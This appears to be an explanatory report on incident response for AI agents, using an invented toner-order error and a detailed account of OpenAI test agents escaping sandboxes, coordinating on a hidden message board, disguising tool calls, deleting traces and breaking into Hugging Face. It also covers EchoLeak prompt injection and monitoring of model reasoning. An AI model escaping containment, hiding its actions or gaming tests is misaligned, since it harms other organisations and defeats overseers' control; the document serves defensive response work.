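# Incident response when an AI system acts on the outside world: stopping it, keeping the evidence, repairing the effects and testing for recurrence

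## What a response procedure for an acting AI system has to do

Incident response is the organised work of noticing harmful events in computer systems, stopping them, finding out what happened, repairing the damage and making a repeat less likely. Organisations developed it mainly to deal with attackers, and they now need it for AI agents as well. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, software tools carry it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Agents send email, buy goods, change databases and file forms. Each change they make outside the AI system is an external effect, and an agent can cause a harmful one even without an attacker. When this happens, responders follow a runbook, which is a written procedure with named owners, steps and decision points.

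### From proposal to receipt

Suppose a company connects an agent to its account with an office supplier and asks for 40 toner cartridges. The supplier sells toner in boxes of ten. The model treats the quantity field as a count of single cartridges and enters 40, which requests 400 cartridges. This request, with its exact arguments (product number, quantity and delivery address), is a proposal, and it has not yet changed anything in the outside world. The company requires a person to approve purchases, and an employee sees "toner, 40" on the approval screen and accepts it. In the execution step, a program attaches the company's credential, a digital key that proves to the supplier who is ordering, and sends the request. The supplier's server accepts the order and returns an order number, which serves as the receipt, evidence from the receiving system of whether an effect happened.

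Each stage is recorded in a different place. The proposal is in the transcript, the full time-ordered record of one agent run, including instructions, reasoning text, tool calls and tool results. The approval is in the company's workflow software, the execution is in a program log, and the order is on the supplier's computers. These records can conflict. The agent's closing message may incorrectly state that 40 cartridges were ordered. If the connection dropped before the order number came back, the transcript may show an error even though the order exists.

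To find out why the wrong order went out, a responder needs a proposal record. This contains the saved proposal, the input the model was given, the model and settings that produced the proposal, and who or what approved it. In this case, the record would show that the approval screen left out the unit of sale, which neither the order number nor the agent's summary would reveal.

If the company's spending limit had rejected the order, or the supplier had run out of toner, the result would have been a near miss, which is an event in which an agent attempts or causes a harmful external effect but a block, a filter or luck prevents the harm. The model makes the same mistake in each case, so a near miss provides the same information about the fault with much less harm.

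### Four jobs and their order

Once somebody notices the toner order, four jobs follow. Containment stops further harmful effects before anyone knows the cause. Evidence preservation saves the transcript, the proposal record, the logs and the receipts. Reconciliation compares what the company intended, what its systems recorded and what exists at the supplier, and corrects each difference. Regression testing turns the failure into a repeatable test that staff run later to detect whether the failure has returned.

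Containment comes first because the agent and the software around it may still be acting. Even after the model is halted, programs commonly resend requests that got no answer, and a queue can still hold orders the model proposed earlier. Microsoft's advice on incident response for AI also puts stopping the harm before investigating it, with the investigation running in parallel from then on.

Responders must preserve evidence soon after stopping the system, because much of it lasts only a limited time. The *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, published in 2012 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends writing a log-retention policy because an organisation may not discover an incident until days, weeks or months later. Microsoft points out that many AI products keep few logs, and keep them briefly, to protect users' privacy, which leaves investigators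 with less evidence. It advises deciding in advance how to balance privacy against the needs of an investigation.

A hasty fix can destroy more evidence than the passage of time does. According to *Incident Response*, a Portland State University course page, the most common mistake is destroying evidence to stop the damage, for example by switching off a computer, which wipes its working memory. The equivalents for an agent are deleting its workspace, rewriting its instructions or moving it to a newer model before anyone has saved the old state. Any of these might stop the bad orders, but it would also erase the conditions that produced them. It is safer to isolate the agent by revoking its credentials, cutting off its network access and pausing its queue, while leaving its files and memory in place.

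Reconciliation also changes records, so it should wait until responders have copied them. If a retry created a second toner order and a responder cancels the first one they find, the company still receives 400 cartridges and now has a muddled order history. Regression testing comes last because it needs the saved record. The steps can overlap when time is short. If the supplier's van leaves in an hour, someone should cancel the shipment while a colleague is still copying logs.

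### The NIST phases and the 2025 revision

The 2012 manual, SP 800-61 Revision 2, divides incident response into a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Lessons from the last phase are used in preparing for the next incident. Eradication means removing what an attacker left behind, such as malicious software or hijacked accounts.

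Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced the manual in April 2025. According to the revision, incidents in 2012 were fairly rare and narrow, and recovery usually took a day or two, so a separate team could handle them in a separate cycle. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months, so the new version spreads the work over the six "Functions" of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general catalogue of security outcomes. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation and are part of everyday risk management. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident response itself. Lessons from all six go into a standing Improvement category, often as soon as someone learns them, instead of waiting for a final review as they did in the old cycle.

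The revision also dropped most of the instructions. Nelson and colleagues judge that the details of handling an incident change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for one static publication to cover. They advise each organisation to document procedures for its most common types of incident and to use whichever life-cycle model suits it, so the four phases remain in use. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) still uses them as its framework, though it credits them to Revision 3, which presents them only as the previous model.

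All four jobs have a place in the new scheme. Containment falls under Respond, as does a high-priority entry on preserving the integrity and provenance of incident data, which means keeping the data unaltered and its origin known. Reconciliation is closest to Recover, and regression testing to Improvement. But the scheme only lists outcomes, so the runbook should specify details such as which of an agent's credentials to revoke first and how to get a list of recent orders from a supplier at night.

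### What an acting AI system changes

In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reviewed public comments to NIST on the security of agents and found wide agreement that established security practice remains relevant but needs adapting. For incident response, the first change is to cover incidents that have no attacker. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, reports that 95% of 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 were unintentional. The sample predates today's agents and contains only incidents that reached the public media, so it is a poor guide to the current proportion, but it does show that accidents are an ordinary kind of AI incident.

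By contrast, all seven examples of an incident in Revision 3 of NIST's guidance describe an attacker, and the definition requires harm to information or systems "without lawful authority". The toner agent had authority, because the company gave it the account and an employee approved the purchase. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a digest of comments to NIST, Microsoft and the AI developer Anthropic objected that the official definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

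The second half of the definition covers violations of an organisation's own security and acceptable-use policies, so a company can bring some agent errors under it by writing limits for agents into those policies. The toner order would still fall outside the definition because it broke no rule. A runbook for agents needs a broader trigger that covers any harmful external effect, or attempt at one, whether or not the agent had permission.

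NIST has begun to work on the gap. At a workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed separate workstreams for attacks on AI systems and for harm from misuse or malfunction. The second would cover harm "particularly to national security and public safety", which would give ordinary commercial mistakes low priority. At the same workshop, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, was still asking which example incidents would justify new guidance.

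Reproducing the failure is harder as well. In conventional software the same input usually triggers the same defect, so a responder can replay it, repair the code and replay it again. Microsoft notes that a language model may produce a harmful output today and a harmless one tomorrow from the same prompt. The original record is therefore more valuable, because responders may not be able to reproduce the failure. A clean re-run is also weaker evidence that a fix worked. If the toner agent misreads the quantity field in one run out of 50, ten re-runs will all come out clean about 82% of the time (0.98 to the power of 10) even if nobody has fixed anything. It takes about 150 runs to reduce that chance to 5%. For the same reason, Microsoft recommends watch periods after a fix, with testing under varied conditions, whereas a conventional patch might need only one successful test.

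An agent's actions can affect systems the organisation does not control. Recovery in Revision 3 mostly means restoring the organisation's own assets, through clean backups, rebuilt systems and changed passwords. The toner order exists on the supplier's computers, so restoring the company's own backups will not cancel it. The responder has to ask the supplier what it received, and then ask it to act. Nelson and colleagues recommend a channel through which third parties can report possible incidents. For agents that channel should be prominent, because the person who receives a wrong order or message often notices it before the agent's owner does. Some effects also bring legal duties to notify.

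One agent may hold credentials for email, cloud storage, a code repository and a payment account. If it orders the wrong amount of toner, revoking its credential for the supplier stops those orders but leaves everything else running. That is enough if the fault is specific to the ordering tool, but not if the agent has a general problem with quantities. The Japan AI Safety Institute describes this as a difficulty in choosing the unit of containment. Responders conventionally isolate a device, a server or an account. An agent can operate across all of these, so responders risk stopping too little or shutting down a whole business process to be safe.

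### Two attempts at a procedure

The Japan AI Safety Institute bases its framework, the AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS), on two measures. Observability is how well an organisation can see what its AI system is doing and why, and it corresponds to the detection and analysis phase. Controllability is how far the organisation can limit the effects, and it corresponds to containment, eradication and recovery. For agents, the institute wants comprehensive records of behaviour, calls to outside services, reasoning and changes to stored memory. It also wants off-switches for individual outside services, modules and memory writes, so that responders can stop the smallest affected unit and leave the rest running.

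One of its scenarios resembles the toner case. A planning agent reads an outside report that contains a hidden malicious instruction, and orders an unauthorised shipment in the middle of the night. In the bad version, the goods have gone by the time staff notice, the developer insists that the model is normal, and the firm that supplied the agent can say only that it received an unexpected command. In the good version, an automatic system blocks the shipping instruction and other work continues. The scenario stops before reconciliation, so it doesn't show anyone recalling the goods in the bad version. The institute presents the book as a conceptual framework and leaves implementation guides and procedures to later documents. Nimura (2026), the institute's chief researcher, adds in the presentation *AI-IRS* that the book does not specifically describe organisational readiness, which would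 include who is on call and who may decide.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the ways attackers can reach AI agents, describes a response procedure. Responders first revoke credentials, block outgoing network traffic, freeze queues and take snapshots of the sandboxes, the isolated environments in which the agent's tools run. They then preserve tamper-evident logs, the conversation history, the documents the agent retrieved and its stored memory. Later steps cover severity, legal advice, notification and root cause. Finally, responders turn the incident into regression tests, as they also do with near misses.

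Following the list in that order protects the evidence. But the survey's separate description of a kill switch includes terminating the sandboxes and has no snapshot step, so a team that built the switch exactly as described could delete files it needed an hour later. The survey's focus on attacks leads to a more serious omission, which is that the procedure has no step for asking an outside system which effects exist there. Dehghantanha starts the procedure at a "suspected compromise", has responders look for the attacker's way in, and limits recovery to rolling back policies and document collections, patching, and changing keys. The procedure also tells responders to classify severity but gives no scale. Together, the two documents cover containment and evidence reasonably well and regression testing in outline, but they barely cover reconciliation.

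### What must exist beforehand

Every agent needs a named owner who can stop it without asking permission. Nelson and colleagues recommend documenting all response roles and giving each one the authority it needs, and they mention that a policy should assign the power to disconnect or shut down technology. The owner need not lead the response. Microsoft separates the incident commander, who makes decisions and draws on experts, from the people with the deepest technical knowledge. For the toner agent, the owner might sit in purchasing and the commander in the security team, with deputies for nights and holidays.

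The owner should keep an inventory of the agent's credentials and tools. Revision 3 already includes inventories of hardware, software, data and suppliers' services. An agent's entry also has to list, for each credential, what it can change, who can revoke it and how, and whom to contact at the receiving organisation. It should include where to find receipts too. Responders will need to read the supplier's order list after cutting the agent off, so they need access that doesn't depend on the agent's credential.

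Severity levels decide how much of the runbook an event sets in motion. Nelson and colleagues suggest judging incidents by factors such as the importance of the affected asset, the effect on operations and data, and recoverability. Microsoft cautions that for AI incidents the context matters more than the usual security metrics: who is affected, and how. Near misses need a place on the scale, or staff will close them as non-events. One possible scale for the toner agent is:

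| Level | Event | Toner example | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A control blocks a harmful action, as designed | The spending limit rejects the 40 boxes | The owner saves the proposal record and adds a regression test |
| 2 | Luck prevents the harm, or staff can undo the effect inside the company's own systems | The supplier is out of toner | The owner also pauses the agent and searches past runs for the same fault |
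| 3 | An effect exists in an outside system and is still reversible | The supplier has accepted the order but not shipped it | All four jobs, starting with a call to the supplier |
| 4 | The effect is irreversible, is still spreading, or threatens people's safety, money or rights | The agent is placing orders with several suppliers | All four jobs, with senior management and lawyers involved |

The scale rates a lucky escape as more serious than a successful block because luck can't be relied on next time. A level 1 event may still deserve a higher rating if the blocked action would have been catastrophic, or if the same block is triggered every day.

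Rehearsals test whether the procedure works. Nelson and colleagues give exercises a high priority and include suppliers in them. Dehghantanha recommends regular drills of the kill switch to check how fast it acts and whether the logs survive, and to record the time to containment. Nimura proposes recreating real incidents, because tests designed before deployment rest on assumptions that may no longer hold in use. In a drill on the toner agent, the owner would revoke the credential while test orders were in the queue, then ask the supplier whether any arrived afterwards. The owner would record the time from the alarm to the last order the supplier accepted, because the supplier may accept several more orders after the agent's dashboard turns red.

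## The Hugging Face intrusion: stopping agents when two organisations each see half the incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face could see the intrusion and close the entry points but did not know who was running the agents. OpenAI could stop them, but it took more than a week to learn that they had broken into another company.

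The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the tests without some of the safeguards in its public products, to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out of their isolated test environments by exploiting flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages to those environments. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, an unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercially available model, carried out the rest.

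### Warnings in May, June and early July

Agents began misusing the package service about two months before the intrusion. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the service asking whether another agent had it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board. On 26 May agents reached the internet through the service. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the response in early July did not know about the message board or what the communication meant.

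On 27 June a security tool detected a port sweep, a systematic check of which services on a network will answer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation, although agents had gained administrator rights over the service the evening before. The technical report gives no reason for this advice. A test of hacking skills normally produces alarming traffic, so the staff may have considered the alert explained once they knew its source. A runbook should require responders to establish both which run caused an alert and whether that run is staying within its limits before they close the alert.

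Heavy traffic from the agents brought the service down late on 4 July. Responders opened an incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and found an unauthorised account and some added programs that could run commands. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version went online at 01:16 on 6 July. The rebuild closed the weakness that had given agents administrator rights, and runs no longer shared one credential. OpenAI restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

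The server repair was quick and careful, but it did not remove the model's tendency to misuse the server. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the message board and the improvised internet access existed. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. Anyone who treated these failures as a test would have concluded that the repair had worked, but on 8 July the model's agents built a new message board in the service.

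### The intrusion and Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, begins at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. The agents first took over a customer's test application at Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a base. On 10 July they found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed on the internet, and on Saturday 11 July they entered Hugging Face's production systems. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one process to having administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of servers managed together).

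METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to find out how the tests were scored. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and traffic on the board fell sharply towards the end of 13 July. At least part of the decline may therefore have been unrelated to anyone's response. Responders should find out why an attack has subsided before they record it as contained.

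Hugging Face detected the intrusion early in the week of 13 July. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security signals, and a combination of those signals exposed the attack. In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company listed what it had done by then:

- It closed the two paths by which a malicious dataset could run code on its servers.
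- It removed the attacker's access and rebuilt the compromised servers.
- It revoked and replaced the affected credentials, and began replacing others as a precaution.
- It tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters.
- It changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The disclosure does not include times for these steps, but the change to the alerts suggests that a weekend had slowed the response. Hugging Face also reported the attack to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. At that stage it was still working out whether the agents had reached customer data. By early August it had concluded that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the tests, according to a statement quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier,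 2026).

### The request that connected the two investigations

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. The alert that led responders to discover what had happened came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a machine that hosted the package service.

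The investigation led to an account at another company's storage service, where the agents had been keeping files. OpenAI preserved the files and arranged to remove them from public view. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among them, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package service. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises a conference talk by OpenAI, identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised that both companies were handling the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

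Preserving the files made the connection possible. If responders had deleted everything in the storage account, they would have removed a public danger but also lost their best lead to the victim.

The companies might have made the connection on 17 July if OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to check whether any of OpenAI's addresses or accounts appeared in the attack. Whether Hugging Face would have found a match depends on how far its investigation had got by then. OpenAI had reason to ask, because it was running hacking tests and had found agents misusing its package service less than two weeks earlier. When an organisation reports an attack by unidentified agents, anyone running similar agents should compare the dates and targets with their own logs. The first message between the two organisations should include addresses, account names and fingerprints of credentials (short codes that let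 two parties compare a secret without revealing it).

Gaps in monitoring delayed OpenAI as well. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, which draws on Reuters reporting, models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not use it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software's ability to catch this kind of behaviour after studying the incident.

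OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, as did the two busiest days of the intrusion. Whoever is on call at the weekend therefore needs the agent owner's authority to stop a run.

Hugging Face's containment was also incomplete, through no fault of its own. It could remove the agents from its servers but could not shut them down, because they were running at OpenAI. Agents were still running there six days after the intrusion ended, and by then they were attacking OpenAI's own research systems.

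### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Before it knew the source of the attack, Hugging Face had to work out what the agents had done. It recovered 17,613 actions, sorted them into about 6,280 groups, and divided the attack into nine phases. According to *Dead drops in public*, an SC Media article by a threat-intelligence team, the record of these actions came from Hugging Face's own logs and from agent logs recovered from the outside base. The number of actions rose from 1,135 on 10 July to 7,677 on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

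Hugging Face used AI agents for much of the analysis. It ran them over the full log to build a timeline, extract technical traces of the attacker, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real effects from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in the log, inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and check such a model before an incident. For a runbook, this means naming the model and the machines it will run on, and rehearsing with an old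 attack log to make sure the model will do the work. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the technical account Hugging Face published on 27 July, explains how it used the model.

AI analysis introduces its own errors. METR also relied heavily on AI agents, because it had about 1,300 very long transcripts and only six days on OpenAI's premises. It used roughly $400,000 worth of model access and called its AI analysts often unreliable. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the AI analysts' main fault was that the reasoning of the agents under investigation often swayed them.

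The records can also be misleading. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their tool calls as different commands. All the cases METR saw were small. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors read. Responders should still compare a transcript with records from the receiving system, and treat those records with caution if agents had administrator rights on that system.

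Because Hugging Face's logs were polluted with agents' monologues and test code that looked like malicious software, SANS, which trains security staff, recommends rebuilding systems from clean copies over trying to reconstruct an attack path that may be partly imaginary. That is sound advice for repairing servers, but rebuilding a server doesn't show whose data was taken, so Hugging Face needed the reconstruction as well. For credentials, it is safer to replace everything the agents might have touched. Staff may replace some keys unnecessarily, but if they rely on the analysis and it misses one, an attacker may still be able to get in.

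Outsiders also held some of the evidence. The threat-intelligence team writing in SC Media had automatically catalogued two public repositories where the agents stored material. It listed 544 files and retrieved 510, including stolen files with most of their contents intact. Investigators can ask threat-intelligence firms for such copies. Deleting a public repository does not undo a leak, because strangers may have copied it within hours.

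Companies also need to correct their first accounts of an incident as the analysis improves. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that both companies revised theirs. Hugging Face, for example, replaced a statement about answer keys with a weaker one about apparent connections. Dubach argues that such changes are not failures as long as each correction is dated and explained.

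### Six levels of containment

The two companies' measures ranged from blocking part of one service to shutting down a family of models. The table sets out six levels, with estimated speeds for an organisation that has prepared the necessary controls.

| Level | Speed | Side effects | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one tool | Seconds to minutes | Other runs that need the tool fail | Very little, since the agent's run continues |
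| End one run | Seconds | The task stops, perhaps with changes half made | Working memory and temporary files |
| Revoke credentials | Minutes for the organisation's own, hours or more for someone else's | Everything that shares the credential stops | Logs that responders can open only with that credential |
| Drain queued work | Minutes to hours | Legitimate jobs wait or need resubmitting | The waiting instructions, if staff delete them without copying |
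| Cut network access | Minutes | All work that needs outside connections stops | Live connections, and logs that travel over the same network |
| Stop a whole class of runs | Minutes with a central switch, days without one | A research programme or business process halts | The temporary state of every run at once |

Blocking a tool is enough when the fault is in the tool and the agent has no substitute. OpenAI blocked certain functions of its package service on 5 and 6 July, but within two days agents found other functions in the same service. On 20 July OpenAI cut off all access to the service from the test environments, and it later removed the service from those environments.

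Ending a run has little effect if agents have left material that other agents can use. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had stored in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. A responder who ends a run should therefore list everything the run has written to shared storage.

Revoking credentials stops an agent from using an account, but it can be difficult. Many of OpenAI's runs shared one credential, so revoking it affected them all, and responders could not tell from a log entry which run had used it. Later, agents obtained the key that the package service uses to sign its credentials. They could then make new credentials as fast as anyone revoked the old ones, so responders have to replace the signing key before revoking credentials. Some credentials belonged to Hugging Face's users, so OpenAI had to ask Hugging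 Face to act.

Draining queued work means removing tasks that are waiting to run, but an agent's queue may be hard to recognise. On Hugging Face's servers, a script left by the agents checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. At OpenAI, the message board held requests and instructions, and responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for it. Agents had also replaced a trusted software image in the package service with one they controlled. The replacement would have run the next time a test machine loaded it, but OpenAI found no sign that any machine did. Responders should stop programs from reading such stores, copy the contents and only then delete them.

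Cutting network access is useful when nobody knows which run is responsible. On 20 July OpenAI initially blocked all outgoing traffic from its research test environments. This stops new commands from leaving, but programs that agents have already placed on someone else's servers can keep running. The owner of those servers has to remove them, which is another reason to contact the other organisation early.

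Stopping a whole class of runs took OpenAI much longer. Responders began ending ExploitGym runs on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. Staff reported all work with the research model's family shut down by 23 July, but OpenAI did not stop the last training and use of the main model and its derivatives until 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. It moved the models to restricted storage instead of deleting them, so that they remain available for later experiments on why they acted as they did. OpenAI is now building a central tool that can halt evaluations by type of work, agent or test. Until such a tool exists, the owner's inventory should also list where each model is running.

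Responders who cannot tell which agents are involved should begin with a broad measure and narrow it as they learn more, because starting with a narrow one gives the agents more time to act each time a measure fails and has to be widened.

### When to take a snapshot first

A snapshot is a copy of a machine's disk, and if possible its working memory, at one moment. Taking one before stopping an agent preserves evidence but gives the agent time to act. On 11 July, the agents attacking Hugging Face averaged more than five recorded actions a minute. At that rate, they could have taken about 50 more actions during a ten-minute snapshot.

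Investigators who let agents continue in order to watch them may also lose evidence. At 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before OpenAI began stopping runs, agents deleted software containers and storage volumes that they had created in its systems.

Responders should immediately stop any agent that is affecting another organisation, gaining further access or deleting traces. They can usually isolate the machine and copy its disk and memory afterwards. If the only quick option is to end the run, they should end it and accept the loss of evidence.

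Responders can take a snapshot first when the agent can no longer reach anything important. On 5 July the package service had already failed, so OpenAI lost nothing by preserving the service's storage before rebuilding it. The rebuild cleared the message board, and the early messages might have disappeared without the snapshot.

Responders often do not know which situation they are in, so they need a time limit. OpenAI has introduced one for the most serious alerts from the software that reads models' reasoning. If the people paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company also aims to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting the behaviour, which allows up to an hour in total. An hour after the alert of 19 July would have been 13:03, well before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. That alert came from an ordinary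 security tool, so the limit should cover those alerts as well. The new rule also means that staff need a reason to let an activity continue. On 27 June they let an evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it.

### Conditions for restarting

OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July because it had repaired a server. Its list of measures for those days does not include trying to break out of the repaired environment or reviewing what the agents had been doing on the message board.

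Anthropic set broader conditions for restarting tests after its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing. It paused outside organisations' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own. Before restarting its own evaluations, Anthropic added a monitor that blocks escape attempts, searched recent transcripts for earlier attempts, and moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026).

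Organisations that run cyber tests on unreleased Claude models with reduced safeguards must now meet further conditions. By default the test environment has no internet access, and staff verify this before every evaluation. They first have the model look for ways out, under close supervision, and tell it to stop and report if it finds one. Every prompt states what is off limits, and a monitor that can end the test watches each run. Staff should also confirm that each task can be solved in principle. The OpenAI case strongly supports this last condition. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

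Anthropic restarted in stages. By 31 August it had resumed its internal and external cyber evaluations and most of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Some high-risk training environments were still paused until a person could review them, and others until a better monitor was ready.

These conditions have weaknesses. Anthropic called its first measures preliminary and was still investigating why its models had acted as they did. Its planned independent review with METR had not taken place. Anthropic also published no pass mark, such as the share of escape attempts the monitor must catch. Restarting before the cause is clear can be reasonable if several independent barriers would contain the same behaviour, but each barrier then needs a test it could fail.

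By August, OpenAI was also approving restarts one type of work at a time. Even lower-risk cyber evaluations did not resume automatically, and its largest planned training run remained on hold. Its new response plan is meant to specify who can approve a restart. The approver should not be someone whose own project is waiting to restart.

A runbook should require staff to reproduce the original failure, show that the repair stops it, and then try other routes to the same result. They should also remove whatever earlier agents left in shared storage. After a restart, they need to monitor every run, because a sample could easily miss the problem. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in the July evaluations used the main message board.

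## What to save about each action the agent proposed

Hugging Face's logs recorded thousands of the agents' actions, but OpenAI held the models and instructions that produced them. To explain why an agent did something, an investigator needs to know what input the model had received, which tools it had and exactly what action it proposed. Much of this information disappears when a run ends, and nobody knows in advance which action will go wrong, so an organisation has to save it for every action that could have an external effect.

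In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) work out what investigators need by asking what evidence would help to identify each possible cause of an incident. The method comes from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes, from management decisions to a mistake in the cockpit.

### Three kinds of cause

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the ordinary code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools). Contextual factors belong to a particular use, such as a vague request, an unavailable tool or a web page containing malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are faults in the agent's behaviour. Ezell and colleagues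 divide them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution, without assuming that a model thinks as a person does. System and contextual factors help to produce these errors, which come immediately before the harm.

The toner order from the first section could have had several causes. The model may never have received the catalogue page stating that the supplier sells toner in boxes of ten (a contextual factor). It may have received the page and overlooked the line, or taken the line into account and still misread the quantity field. The supplier receives the same order in every case, but the fix differs. Adding the catalogue page to the model's input would work only if the page was missing.

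Researchers found a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, that allowed an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning text and its outputs. They would also need the change logs for Copilot's defences to judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate.

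### What goes in a report and what stays in storage

The framework separates the incident report, which may circulate widely, from the fuller material that developers and deployers (the organisations that run an agent) keep for investigators who ask for it.

| Information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and identifiers |
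| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, settings such as the random seed | Design and training documents, a log of changes, and a secure way to run the same version |
| Tools | Name, version, available actions, access requirements, instructions for use, and the user data the tool collects | Calls the agent attempted, results, errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

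It is easy to forget to save the tool's state. If another run had left ten boxes of toner in the supplier's online basket, the company could receive the wrong amount even though the agent's request was correct.

*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter list. It recommends saving at least the prompts, the outputs, the tool calls, the searches of stored documents, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. When several agents work together, separate events are not enough, so it also recommends giving each record an identifier that links it to the rest of the workflow. Neither list includes a person's approval, which a runbook for agents should add.

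Ezell and colleagues did not test whether investigators with this information find the right cause. Some evidence comes from *Hearsay* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models and a panel of people read the records of agent runs and answered questions about them. Readers could name the fault from the record alone in up to nine runs out of ten. They were much worse at noticing tampering, and even the best reader noticed only half of the alterations. A detailed log is therefore very useful for diagnosis, but it needs further protection before anyone relies on it in a dispute.

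### One filled-in proposal record

The record below applies these lists to the toner order. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and context | System prompt, version 12. Employee's message: "Order 40 toner cartridges for the Leeds office" | What did people ask for? |
| Retrieved documents | Saved copy of the catalogue page, which lists product T-410 as "box of 10" | What information did the model have? |
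| Model and sampling settings | Exact model version, released 14 September 2026. Temperature 0.7. Random seed not available from the provider | Which system made the proposal, and can anyone run it again? |
| Tool definitions | "Create order", version 3, which describes the quantity field only as "a whole number" | What did the model know about the tool? |
| Proposed call and arguments | Create order: product T-410, quantity 40, deliver to Leeds. 09:14:02 UTC | What exactly did the model ask to do? |
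| Policy decision | Value €18,000, below the €20,000 limit. Rule 7 requires a person's approval | Which automatic checks ran, and with what result? |
| Approver and what the approver saw | Employee 0417 accepted at 09:21:37. Saved screen: "toner, 40" | Who allowed the action, and on what information? |
| Execution time | 09:21:40, using supplier credential 3 | When did the request go out, and under whose authority? |
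| Receipt | Supplier's order 88213, accepted at 09:21:41: 40 boxes, 400 cartridges | What happened in the outside system? |

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, and the seed is the number that starts the random process.

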